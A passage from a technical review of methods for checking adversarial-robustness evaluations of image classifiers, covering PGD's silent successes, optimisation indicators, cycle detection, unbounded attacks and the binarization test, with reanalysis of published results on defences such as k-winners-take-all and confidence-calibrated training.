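PGD can also reach an adversarial example and then leave it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. The loss falls until 0.522 and rises after that, and the model is wrong only between 0.515 and 0.525. The first step takes the pixel to 0.52, where the model is wrong. The loss is still falling there, so the second step goes to 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53, where the model is right. The third step goes to 0.51, and the run then alternates between 0.53 and 0.51 until it stops. If the attack returns its last point, the tester records a failure.

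I₃ equals 1 if the returned point is not adversarial but another point on the path is, and 0 otherwise. Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success. They found the fault in the PGD implementations of the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial examples: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They think earlier versions most likely had the same problem, so they want defences tested with these libraries to be re-evaluated. When they repeated a published attack on a detector of Windows malware, I₃ equalled 1 for 12 per cent of the programs. They fix the fault with a wrapper around the attack that stores the best point found so far and returns it at the end.

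The libraries have been slow to adopt this repair. The PGD source code in Torchattacks' online documentation still returns the last point without comparing it with earlier ones. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard PGD in the other three libraries does not check for an adversarial example during the run. The paper discusses the missing check as a source of wasted computation, but without it the attack also cannot recognise an adversarial example and keep it. Foolbox has since had one further release, 3.3.4, and its entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* does not mention a correction to PGD.

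AutoAttack has a related fault. It returns the original input if it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless when the attack runs directly on the target, because the original input and a failed perturbation both count as failures. But in a transfer attack, a perturbation that narrowly fails to fool the surrogate might still fool the target. AutoAttack discards that perturbation, so the tester tries the unchanged image on the target instead.

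The other indicators show only that a failed attack is unreliable evidence of robustness, but when I₃ triggers on a deterministic model, the attack has found an adversarial example, so the input is certainly not robust. The reported robust accuracy is too high by the share of inputs on which this happened, and the tester can subtract that share without rerunning the attack.

A randomised model can misclassify a point on the path by chance. If it errs on 2 per cent of its evaluations regardless of the perturbation, a path of 50 points contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.64. The tester therefore has to evaluate a misclassified point many more times before counting it as adversarial.

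### Incomplete optimisation

I₄ tests whether the loss was still falling when the attack stopped. The raw loss often goes up and down, so Pintor and colleagues first replace it with a running minimum. If the losses are 2.0, 1.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1, the running minimum is 2.0, 1.2, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Let Mᵢ be its value after step i of a run with n steps. The indicator uses the share of the total fall that came in the last k steps:

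D(x) = (Mₙ₋ₖ − Mₙ) / (M₀ − Mₙ).

With k = 10, I₄ triggers if D reaches 1 per cent. For example, if the running minimum starts at 2.0, is at 0.8 ten steps before the end and finishes at 0.5, D is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. A fifth of the progress came in the last ten steps, so the attack should continue with more iterations or a larger step size.

Because D is a ratio, it can detect an attack that hardly moves. Two of the published evaluations that Pintor and colleagues repeated used PGD without the sign operation, so each step was proportional to a very small gradient. Mean D was 0.17 for one defence and 0.07 for the other, and the indicator correctly triggered on both. The first attack had 50 steps. A loss that falls at a constant rate over 50 steps gives D = 10/50 = 0.2, so this attack was still descending almost as fast at the end as at the start.

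In a run of ten steps, though, the last ten steps are the whole run, so Mₙ₋ₖ is M₀ and D is 1 whenever the loss has fallen at all. An ensemble defence evaluated with ten steps had a mean D of 1.00000 with a standard deviation of zero. The warning was right in that case, since later attacks with more steps did much better, but D would also have been 1 if every run had converged after three steps. Ten steps is the default in Torchattacks, so I₄ triggers on every default run that reduces the loss.

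A second result doesn't fit the formula. Pintor and colleagues say their test of random input transformations also used a ten-step attack, but they report a mean D of 0.006. Under the formula, each input should give 1, or 0/0 if the loss never fell. Either the attack had more steps than they state or the software computed D differently. The published pseudo-code does differ from the formula in two ways. It starts the window one step earlier, which in a ten-step run is before the first step, and it divides by the range of the raw loss instead of the running minimum. In the example with D = 0.2, a single spike to 52 during the run would increase the denominator from 1.5 to 51.5, so D would fall to about 0.006 and I₄ would not trigger.

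Very long runs have the opposite problem from short ones. If the loss falls at a constant rate for 2,000 steps, D is 10/2,000, or 0.5 per cent, and I₄ stays at 0 although the attack has not slowed down. A large early fall can hide later progress in the same way. Suppose the loss is the margin, which is negative when the model is wrong, and it falls from 40 to 0.4 ten steps before the end, then to 0.1 at the end. D is 0.3/39.9, about 0.75 per cent, so the run counts as complete, although four more steps at the same rate would have produced an adversarial example. A tester who uses the margin can avoid this error by comparing the recent fall with the distance left to zero, which D does not measure.

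A plateau is harder to deal with because the attack has stopped making progress. Defensive distillation had a mean D of 0 in an evaluation that reported 95 per cent robust accuracy, although the defence was broken. I₁ detects this plateau because the gradient is already zero at x. But if the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.8 in 20 steps and the attack then spends 30 steps on a flat region, I₁ is 0 because there was a gradient at the start, and D is 0 because the loss did not change at the end. An attack that had reached the lowest loss in the allowed region would give the same values. Pintor and colleagues have a separate check for bad local minima, which runs the attack without a budget.

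### Runs that repeat themselves

In at least one kind of run, a repeated point proves that more steps would be useless. When PGD attacks a deterministic model with a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier point, it will therefore repeat the same points forever, as the pixel did between 0.51 and 0.53. Doldo and colleagues store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each perturbation and stop the attack when a perturbation recurs.

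They tested this on 12 published models trained to resist attack, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy was identical with and without the early stop. On eight of the models, the median failed run began to repeat after 33 to 88 steps, depending on the model. On two models for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, at least half of the failed runs used all 1,000 steps without repeating. So a run can stop once it starts to cycle, but some runs don't cycle within an ordinary number of steps.

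Doldo and colleagues attribute the cycles to a loss maximum that lies outside the budget. The attack then reaches the edge of the allowed region, where the projection and the fixed step size move it back and forth between the same few points. They often saw this on inputs they describe as robust. However, a cycle shows only that this run, from this starting point and with this step size, will never succeed, not that the input is robust.

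Their comparison with other searches shows that PGD can miss adversarial examples even when its runs have gone as far as they can. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with cycle detection left a robust accuracy of 59.61 per cent. The failed runs lasted only 35 steps on average out of a possible 500, so nearly all must have ended in a cycle. Restarting from a new random point after each cycle reduced robust accuracy to 59.34 per cent, and APGD reduced it to 58.38 per cent. The test set has 10,000 images, so APGD fooled the model on at least 123 images where PGD had failed. The model classified 8,353 clean images correctly, and PGD fooled it on 2,392 of them. PGD's miss rate on this model was therefore at least 123 out of 2,515 (2,392 + 123), or 4.9 per cent.

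On another CIFAR-10 model, APGD was weaker than PGD, leaving a robust accuracy of 70 per cent compared with PGD's 59 per cent. A tester who used only one of the attacks and stopped when its runs converged would have overestimated the robustness of one of the two models.

### Transfer failure

I₅ applies when the attacker optimises the perturbation on a surrogate. It equals 1 if the result fools the surrogate but not the target. This typically happens when the surrogate omits part of the defence, such as a component without a derivative or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Pintor and colleagues treat I₅ as a measure of whether an attack is adaptive, meaning designed for the defence under test. Researchers had previously judged this subjectively.

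Pintor and colleagues give the example of a defence that compresses images as JPEGs. The original evaluation attacked the network without the compression, using DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. When they repeated this attack and passed the resulting images to the model with compression, robust accuracy was 85 per cent. DeepFool leaves an image only just across the decision boundary of the network without compression, so the slight change from compression can be enough to move it back. An attack that aims for high confidence in the wrong class leaves more room for such changes, and attacks of that kind later broke the defence.

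The definition in the text applies only to the returned point, while the pseudo-code requires that no point on the path fool the target. If one does, I₃ triggers instead, which is more useful because the attacker already has an adversarial example. The pseudo-code's check requires running the target on every point of the path, even though the attack never used the target.

A transfer failure can occur when the target is robust. For example, perturbations made on an undefended network may fool that network on every image but have little effect on an adversarially trained one. I₅ would correctly trigger whenever the transfer failed, since an attack that didn't account for the target's training is weak evidence about the target. But I₅ can't distinguish a robust target from one that only differs from the surrogate.

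I₅ also doesn't detect every bad surrogate. If the attack fails on the surrogate too, the indicator is 0. It is also 0 when BPDA uses a poor approximation of the derivative, because BPDA has no separate surrogate for the attack to fool.

### The indicators of 2021

The 2021 version of the paper had five indicators. The later version kept two of them, silent success and transfer failure, but dropped the ways the other three used the path. The first of those three was the break-point angle. Pintor and colleagues scaled the loss and the step count from 0 to 1 and measured the angle at the bend in the loss curve. A curve that drops at once and then stays flat has a bend of about 90 degrees and a score near 0. The score rises towards 1 as the curve approaches a straight line, which suggests that the attack needed more steps or larger ones.

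The second, the increasing-loss indicator, measured the area under the parts of the curve where the loss went up. It is 0 if the loss falls at every step and approaches 1 if the loss keeps rising. The third was the share of points on the path where the gradient was exactly zero.

Here are the average scores for some of the attacks in that version. "Repaired" means PGD after the changes that the indicators suggested.

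| Defence and attack | Break-point angle | Increasing loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, original PGD | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% |
| k-winners-take-all, repaired PGD | 0.48 | 0.55 | 6% |
| Distillation, original PGD | 0.98 | 0 | 94% |
| Distillation, APGD | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Distillation, repaired PGD | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble, original PGD | 0.76 | 0 | 38% |
| Diverse ensemble, APGD | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0% |

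The scores usually fell when the attack improved, and Pintor and colleagues report a strong correlation between robust accuracy and the average of all five scores. But the break-point angle has no usable threshold, because the loss curve can bend gently even in an attack that works. It was 0.43 for an attack that missed most of the adversarial examples on k-winners-take-all and 0.48 for the repaired attack that found them. APGD scored 0.40 on distillation even though it fooled the model on every image.

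D replaced the break-point angle and is easier to interpret because it measures recent progress directly, but it is worse on plateaus. A flat loss curve is a straight line, so distillation scored 0.98 on the old indicator and 0 on the new one. The old count of zero gradients covered the whole path, unlike I₁, so it would detect a run that became stuck after a good start. Testers can still compute this count from the gradient sizes that SecML-Torch records.

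Loss variability, V(x), replaced the increasing-loss indicator. The old indicator had the advantage of testing the region the attack travelled through, whereas V(x) samples only points very close to the input. But the loss can rise either because the surface is rugged or because the steps are too large for a smooth one, as with the pixel that overshot 0.522. The 2021 version recommends trying a smaller step size and then, if the loss still rises, a different loss function. V(x) avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't depend on the attack's step size.

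### Loss curves and failure times

Durgule tested whether such records also indicate how robust a model is. The study trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model, each from a single random start. Robust accuracy was measured on all 10,000 test images, with three random starts for the attack.

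The study's main comparison is between the two adversarially trained models. Their mean losses at the end of the attack were 0.388 and 0.440, a difference of about 12.5 per cent, while their robust accuracies were 8.35 and 68.24 per cent. Durgule concludes that mean loss doesn't reliably distinguish weak models from strong ones. But the two pairs of numbers come from different perturbation budgets:

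| Training budget | Final mean loss, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

At ε = 0.1, where Durgule measured similar losses, the robust accuracies were also similar, differing by only 2.3 percentage points. The large difference in robustness appears at ε = 0.2, but the paper doesn't present the loss curves Durgule recorded for that budget.

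Those curves would probably look different. At ε = 0.2, the attack fooled the first model on about 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. When a model misclassifies an image, its probability for the true class is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. The mean loss over the points the attack found must therefore be at least 0.62, well above the 0.388 recorded at ε = 0.1. The second model's loss would also be higher at the larger budget, but we can't tell how far apart the two losses would be without the recorded values.

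Durgule's conclusion may still be right, because there are reasons to doubt mean loss as a measure of robustness other than the contrast between 8 and 68 per cent. The model with the higher loss at ε = 0.1 was also slightly more robust there, the reverse of what one would expect if loss measured vulnerability. Mean loss also can't determine robust accuracy, since models with the same mean can have different accuracies. If every image has a loss of 0.385, the true class always has a probability of 0.68 and the model is always right. If 85 per cent of images have a loss of 0.1 and the model misclassifies the rest with a loss of 2.0, the mean is again 0.385, but the model is right only 85 per cent of the time.

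The two models' gradient alignment differed clearly at the start of the attack, although the abstract describes it as similar. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 (standard deviation 0.208) for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 (standard deviation 0.300) for the other. The second model's alignment rose later in the run. Because this model was the more robust of the two, poorly aligned gradients at the first step are not enough to conclude that a model's robustness comes from gradient masking.

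Durgule found that the most informative record was steps-to-failure, the first step at which the model misclassifies the image. On the ordinary model, most images were misclassified after the first update. On the model trained at ε = 0.1, the first errors were spread across the run, and on the model trained at ε = 0.2, many images were never misclassified. The advantage over mean loss is partly true by definition, because the share of images never misclassified during the 20 steps is itself a robust accuracy, measured with one start instead of three.

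The reported separation between the two adversarially trained models is also hard to explain. The histogram is for ε = 0.1 as well. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives survival rates of about 85 and 89 per cent among correctly classified images, and an attack with one start should leave slightly more survivors than an attack with three starts, so both distributions should have most of their images at the end. Durgule gives no survival rates for the recorded runs that would account for the difference. The evidence also comes from one dataset and one architecture, as Durgule acknowledges.

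When the attack fails on an image, steps-to-failure is known only to exceed the length of the run. The images on which the attack succeeded can help a tester judge whether the run was long enough. If new successes are still appearing at steps 18, 19 and 20 of a 20-step run, the attack would probably succeed on some of the remaining images by step 40. If the last success came at step 6, another 20 steps are unlikely to change much. On the 12 models that Doldo and colleagues attacked, the median success took two or three steps and the mean was never above eight, although a few images needed far longer. However, the CIFAR-10 model on which PGD missed at least 123 vulnerable images had a mean of only 3.2 steps, so early successes help predict only whether running the same search for longer would find more adversarial examples.

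## Tests in which an adversarial example is known to exist

A known-answer test runs the attack on a problem where an adversarial example certainly exists, so every failure is a miss that the tester can count. But the tester has to alter the original problem to make the answer known, and an attack may do better or worse on the altered problem. Pintor and colleagues remove only the perturbation budget, while Zimmermann and colleagues keep the budget but replace the model's last layer.

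### Attacks without a budget

I₆, the last of the six indicators from Pintor and colleagues, tests whether the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. Without a limit, the attack may turn a photograph of a cat into any image, including a photograph of a dog. The tester can therefore confirm that an adversarial example exists by checking that the model classifies one dog photograph correctly. If the attack still can't produce an image that the model labels as something other than "cat", I₆ equals 1 for that input. Pintor and colleagues run this check on ten inputs and report a problem if I₆ equals 1 for any of them. They attribute such failures to bad local minima, for example flat regions where the search gets stuck, and recommend changing the loss.

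An attack that fails without a budget must have missed an adversarial example somewhere in the space of all images, but there may be none within ε. For example, suppose an image is a single pixel with value 0.50 and the budget is 0.03. The margin falls steadily from 1.2 at 0.40 to 0.2 at 0.60, rises again, and drops below zero only beyond 0.80. With the budget, PGD moves to 0.53, where the margin is lowest within the allowed range, and correctly finds no adversarial example. Without the budget, it settles at 0.60 and never reaches 0.80, so I₆ triggers even though the original result was right.

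The check also depends on how far the attack can move the input. In the evaluation of the ensemble trained for diversity, PGD took ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Starting from x, it could change no pixel by more than 0.030, so removing only the budget would leave the attack's path and its failures unchanged. I₆ triggered on three of ten inputs for this defence, but the attack's main fault was that it ran for too few steps, which I₄ had already detected. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48 per cent to zero.

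### Six published models

Pintor and colleagues ran the check on six published CIFAR-10 models whose robustness claims they had no prior reason to reject. They attacked each model with APGD at ε = 8/255, once with cross-entropy and once with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss computed from the logits and designed not to change when all of them are rescaled. Of the six indicators, only I₆ triggered. It triggered on all six models, and they called all the evaluations unreliable.

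One way to test that verdict is to check later robustness figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. The paper *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, so that the listed figures don't depend only on AutoAttack. The table compares Pintor and colleagues' results on 100 images with the leaderboard's figures as of April 2026. It names each model by the first author of the work that introduced it.

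| Model | Inputs that triggered I₆, of 10 (cross-entropy, DLR) | Robust accuracy under APGD (cross-entropy, DLR) | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 10, 10 | 90%, 90% | not listed |
| Carmon | 4, 3 | 59%, 55% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag | 4, 4 | 62%, 57% | 57.14% |
| Wu | 4, 3 | 62%, 59% | 60.04% or 56.17% |
| Ding | 2, 2 | 47%, 49% | 41.44% |
| Rebuffi | 4, 5 | 64%, 65% | 56.66% to 66.56% |

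The leaderboard lists two models from Wu's paper and five from Rebuffi's. A robust accuracy near 60 per cent measured on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, so none of the last five rows shows a clear drop. Among the models with a single entry, Ding's has the largest gap, at 5.6 points below the better APGD result. Ding's model also triggered I₆ on the fewest inputs.

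For the Carmon, Sehwag, Wu and Ding models, the lowest known robust accuracy is the AutoAttack figure, so no submitted attack has improved on it. For Rebuffi's models, the original evaluation gave a figure at most 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack's. Submitted attacks reduced the robust accuracy of other models below the AutoAttack figure, from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent for a k-winners-take-all network and from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent for a network built on differential equations.

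If "unreliable" means that the measured robust accuracy was far too high, I₆ therefore seems to have raised a false alarm on these five models. The evidence is not conclusive, because the leaderboard's figures also come from attacks that failed. The leaderboard may also lack some results from Liu, Peng and Tang, who reported improving the best known evaluation of 29 leading defences. But the errors that Pintor and colleagues corrected elsewhere often inflated robust accuracy by 50 points or more, and years of public testing have found no comparable error for these five models.

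The cause of the false alarms is unclear. Pintor and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network from the Robustness library, which had a robust accuracy of 48 per cent (RobustBench gives 49.25 per cent for the library's model), and I₆ stayed at 0. Their test used PGD with 100 steps of 0.03 instead of APGD, so either the attack or the model could explain the difference in I₆. Running the same PGD without a budget on the other five models would help to separate these explanations.

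### The model with near-uniform predictions

The sixth model is different. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained a network to become less confident as an image moves away from a training example, and then to reject images on which its confidence is low. For a perturbation δ, the training target gives the true class the probability

λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ,

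and each other class (1 − λ)/K. K is the number of classes and ρ is 10. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, so on CIFAR-10 the target is 0.41 for the true class and 0.065 for each of the others. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the probabilities are 0.101 and 0.0999. The network learns to continue these near-uniform predictions beyond the budget as well, which probably explains why APGD got stuck on all ten inputs even when it could move as far as it liked.

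The model classifies 89.9 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a robust accuracy of 90 per cent on 100 images means that APGD found almost no adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues had already found far more with attacks designed for the model. They maximised the highest confidence in any wrong class, accepted a step only if it improved that objective, reduced the step size otherwise, and started some runs from the unperturbed image. They measured a robust error of 68.4 per cent at ε = 0.03 using seven kinds of attack and many restarts, counting only images that could pass the confidence threshold.

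That error rate gives an upper bound on ordinary robust accuracy. The threshold keeps at least 99 per cent of correctly classified clean images, so the error rate's denominator includes at least 0.99 × 0.899, or 89 per cent, of the test images. Confident errors therefore exist for at least 0.684 × 0.89, or 61 per cent, of all images, and ordinary robust accuracy is at most about 39 per cent. APGD's figure of 90 per cent was more than 50 points too high, and I₆ triggered correctly.

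Attacks on this kind of model also need many more attempts. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the robust error was 23.6 per cent for the best single run and 39.1 per cent for all 84 runs combined. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1 and 56.0 per cent.

Defences with known faults can also have low counts, so we cannot treat a count of ten as a real problem and a count of two to five as a false alarm. The ensemble's evaluation triggered I₆ on only three inputs, and the evaluation of k-winners-take-all on only four, although both had badly overestimated robustness. No input triggered I₆ in the tests of the JPEG defence, whose robust accuracy fell to about 1 per cent once Pintor and colleagues had repaired the attack. This is probably because a perturbation with no limit can change an image so much that compression no longer undoes it.

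Ten inputs are also too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if the check triggers on none of them, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that rate is 26 per cent.

### Planting an adversarial example

The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues keeps ε as it is. It applies to a classifier with two parts: a feature extractor, which covers every layer except the last, and a linear readout, which turns the features into logits. The test leaves the feature extractor alone and gives it a new readout that has an adversarial example within the budget. For each test image x, the tester proceeds as follows:

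1. Draw many random points inside the allowed region and one or more on its edge.
2. Run all of these points, and x itself, through the feature extractor.
3. Train a new linear readout with two classes, one for x and the inner points and one for the edge points. It must separate them perfectly. If it can't, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier, starting from x.
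5. Run a random search on the same classifier for comparison.

An edge point is within the budget and has a different label from x, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds this point or any other adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 to pass. One minus the score estimates the miss rate β on the planted problems.

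They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, 999 inner points and a single edge point. The edge point was a corner of the region, where every pixel changes by the full ε. A gap of 5 per cent of the budget separated the inner points from the edge. They also rescaled the new readout's weights so that its logits covered the same range as the original ones, because very large or small logits alone can make an attack fail, as in Croce and Hein's example.

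Even with perfect separation, the decision boundary can go in more than one place. Zimmermann and colleagues put it 99.9 per cent of the way from the nearest inner point to the planted point, measured in feature space. This shrinks the adversarial region and makes it harder to find by chance.

A simplified case shows why gradients can still find the planted adversarial example. Suppose the features are linear within the budget ε and the readout's score is Σ sᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i and each sᵢ is +1 or −1. The planted point is δᵢ = εsᵢ, which scores 3,072ε on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values. A random corner, where each δᵢ is +ε or −ε at random, has a score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 55ε, so a few hundred random corners have practically no chance of coming close. The gradient gives all 3,072 signs at once, so a single step across the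 budget lands on the planted point.

For a linear score with other weights, the corner that matches the signs of the weights scores at least as high as the planted corner, and usually higher, so the attack can succeed without finding the planted point. If the features are not linear and the feature extractor masks its gradients, the attack loses this advantage and does little better than random search.

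Random search measures how hard the planted problem is. In principle, it should use about as many model evaluations as the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 200 points from inside the region and 200 from its corners, because the corners gave random search a better chance of success. An attack score of 0.98 is good evidence for the attack if random search succeeds on 2 per cent of images, but poor evidence if it succeeds on 90 per cent. The tester can make the problem harder by adding inner points or easier by adding edge points.

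A good attack can fail the test if the problem is too hard, since the planted adversarial example may be harder to find than any natural one. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack has a nearly perfect score. If the attack doesn't reach such a score on any version, it fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares its score with that of random search. A tester who wants the attack to pass has an incentive to keep relaxing the problem, so a reported score means little without the random-search score and the test settings.

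One example is a defence by Mustafa and colleagues that constrains a network's hidden layers. Its robust accuracy was 32.32 per cent under the original PGD attack, 8.16 per cent under APGD, and 0.71 per cent under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. As the decision boundary moved closer to the planted adversarial example, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0. So FAB was the best of the three at finding both naturally occurring adversarial examples and the hardest planted ones.

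### Defences with a detector

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an adversarial example must both change the label and get past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and redraw edge points until they find one that it accepts. They then train the readout on these points, which guarantees that there is an adversarial example the detector accepts. They call this the regular test. Some attacks also need a normal image of the other class to imitate. For these attacks, the tester adds accepted points from outside the budget and trains the readout to give them the same label as the edge points.

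The detector was designed for the original classifier and may reject very little in the new problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass the regular test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector must reject the planted point. The attack succeeds only if it changes the label and triggers the detector.

Together, the two tests expose an attack that ignores the detector. Let u be the probability that the detector accepts the point where such an attack ends. If u is about the same in both tests, the attack scores at most u in the regular test and at most 1 − u in the inverted one. At least one of its scores is therefore no higher than about 0.5, and passing requires 0.95 in each test.

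The results for a detector by Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. The original attack did not account for the detector and scored 0.26 in the regular test and 0.63 in the inverted one, a total of 0.89. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a version of PGD that optimises the input both to be misclassified and to match the internal features of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 0.99 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

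### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences and to stronger attacks on the same defences. Eleven of the 13 original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. The paper plots most scores without printing their values, but Zimmermann and colleagues mark every attack as a pass or a fail:

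| Original attack | Stronger attack | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | k-winners-take-all; thermometer encoding; teacher-guided training; error-correcting output codes; class prototypes; statistical detector; feature-attribution detector |
| Fail | Fail | constrained hidden layers; mixup inference; Adversarial Interpolation; honeypot detector |
| Pass | Pass | Feature Scatter; mixed-precision ensemble |

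Yang and colleagues developed the feature-attribution detector. The other previously unbroken defence was teacher-guided training, by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack in its original evaluation scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted adversarial example on 96 per cent of images. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to inspect the code. They found that the evaluation had not frozen the network's batch normalisation statistics, the averages used to rescale activations, so the network changed while the attack was running. With the statistics frozen and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

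The two original attacks that passed were also flawed, for different reasons. The attack on the mixed-precision ensemble tried to move each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label. If the model had mistaken a cat for a dog, the attack could correct the error by moving the image from "dog" back to "cat". The binarization test can't detect this mistake because its new classifier labels every starting image correctly, so the predicted and true labels match. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to a software integration bug, where a correct component receives the wrong input.

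For Feature Scatter, random search succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the images, and even 9,999 inner points did not make the problem hard enough. A tester who compared the attack with random search, as recommended, would have treated this pass as weak evidence. Gomes's measures of the loss surface, which don't rely on a known answer, did flag Feature Scatter, so they were more useful than the test in this case.

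The four stronger attacks that failed the test had still broken their defences. Adversarial examples that an attack has already found remain valid even if it scores low on the test. A low score suggests that the attack may be missing others, as FAB showed for the defence with constrained hidden layers.

If all 13 stronger attacks count as sound evaluations, nine of the 13 sound evaluations passed the test, as did two of the 13 flawed ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that an evaluation is sound by 4.5, and a fail multiplies them by about 0.36. If one evaluation in ten is sound to begin with, a pass raises the probability from 10 to 33 per cent. These estimates are crude because some of the stronger attacks were probably still suboptimal. The sample also consists entirely of breakable defences, so it doesn't show how often a sound attack on a robust model would fail the test.

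### Why a pass is not enough

Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be adequate. Passing is necessary if any sufficiently strong attack can solve the test, as they originally presented it, but that holds only if the planted problem isn't too hard. Passing isn't sufficient because the planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. The new readout can use any difference between the features of x and those of the planted point, however meaningless. In the original model, another class has to score higher than the true one, which may happen only in a small part of the allowed region, away from the direction in which the loss first rises.

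The results for Yang's detector show how large this difference can be. The original attack left 99 per cent robust accuracy, and the stronger one left less than 12 per cent. If both figures come from comparable settings, the original attack found at most 0.01/0.88, or about 1 per cent, of the natural adversarial examples it could have found. This limit assumes perfect accuracy without an attack, and any lower accuracy would reduce it. On planted examples, the same attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time in the regular test.

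A perfect score bounds the miss rate only on planted problems. With no failures on 512 images, the 95 per cent confidence limit on that rate is about 0.6 per cent. This is much tighter than the bound from ten runs of I₆, but 0.006 is not a valid β in Bayes' rule for the original model, because the planted problem replaces the original readout and the test can't detect a fault that lies only there. A network deliberately trained to hide its adversarial examples could also invalidate the inference from planted problems to the original model.

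The test also requires an architecture whose readout the tester can replace. For a classifier that compares an image's features with class prototypes, Zimmermann and colleagues assigned one prototype to the inner points and another to the edge point, then retrained the layer before the prototypes. They expect the test to be harder to adapt to classifiers that compare how likely an image is under several generative models, and they ask the designers of unusual defences to develop their own versions of the test. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, as all their experiments took about 2,500 hours in total on consumer graphics cards.

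### Active and passive checks

Zimmermann and colleagues call their test active and the indicators from Pintor and colleagues passive, because the indicators detect signs that something went wrong. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a claimed proof by pointing to an error in one line, without proving that the theorem is false. In adversarial robustness, critics have usually had to break a defence to get its evaluation rejected. A failed binarization test is meant to be enough to reject the evaluation, but not to show that the defence is weak.

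Their argument is strongest for faults that nobody has thought of. An indicator detects only the type of fault it was designed for, whereas the low score for teacher-guided training revealed an unfrozen batch normalisation layer that no indicator checks for. The test also works for attacks that use no gradients, since it needs only their final result. The passive checks, however, examine the original model and often identify the cause of a failure, while a test score of 0.04 doesn't show whether the loss, the step size or the code needs changing. I₆, the failure of an unbounded attack, has features of both approaches. An adversarial example is known to exist, as in the test, but the model is left unchanged, as in the passive checks. Zimmermann and colleagues cite it as an example of the passive approach.

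A later evaluation applied both kinds of check to "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and from several noisy, rescaled copies of the image. Its designers had shown that an unbounded attack starting from a blank image could produce something recognisably cat-like, which suggested that the gradients were useful, at least for large perturbations. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 47.9 per cent on CIFAR-100.

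*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that the original evaluation found the planted adversarial example only 60 per cent of the time. The rule that combined the layers' predictions caused much of the problem. The evaluators attacked a copy of the model that simply averaged those predictions, averaged gradients over the model's randomness, and transferred the resulting examples to the real model. With these and other changes, they reduced robust accuracy to about 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. An unbounded attack had worked well on the defence despite severe gradient masking within the perturbation budget, so it failed to reveal the masking, the opposite error to I₆'s false alarms.

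The planted examples were again easier to find than the natural ones. Attacks eventually reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 78 points, from 88.9 per cent on clean images to 10.9 per cent. AutoAttack had missed about 51 of those points, a miss rate of at least 65 per cent. The original evaluation's miss rate on the planted problems was 40 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the model is random and the evaluators attacked only 100 images.

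The first version of the same evaluation also had a bug that planting an adversarial example doesn't test for. The bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, so the evaluation reported invalid successes. Stanislav Fort, who designed the defence, found the bug. In the corrected version of their PGD attack, the evaluators saved the final images to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original defence.

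## What the indicators and standard attack suites found on published defences

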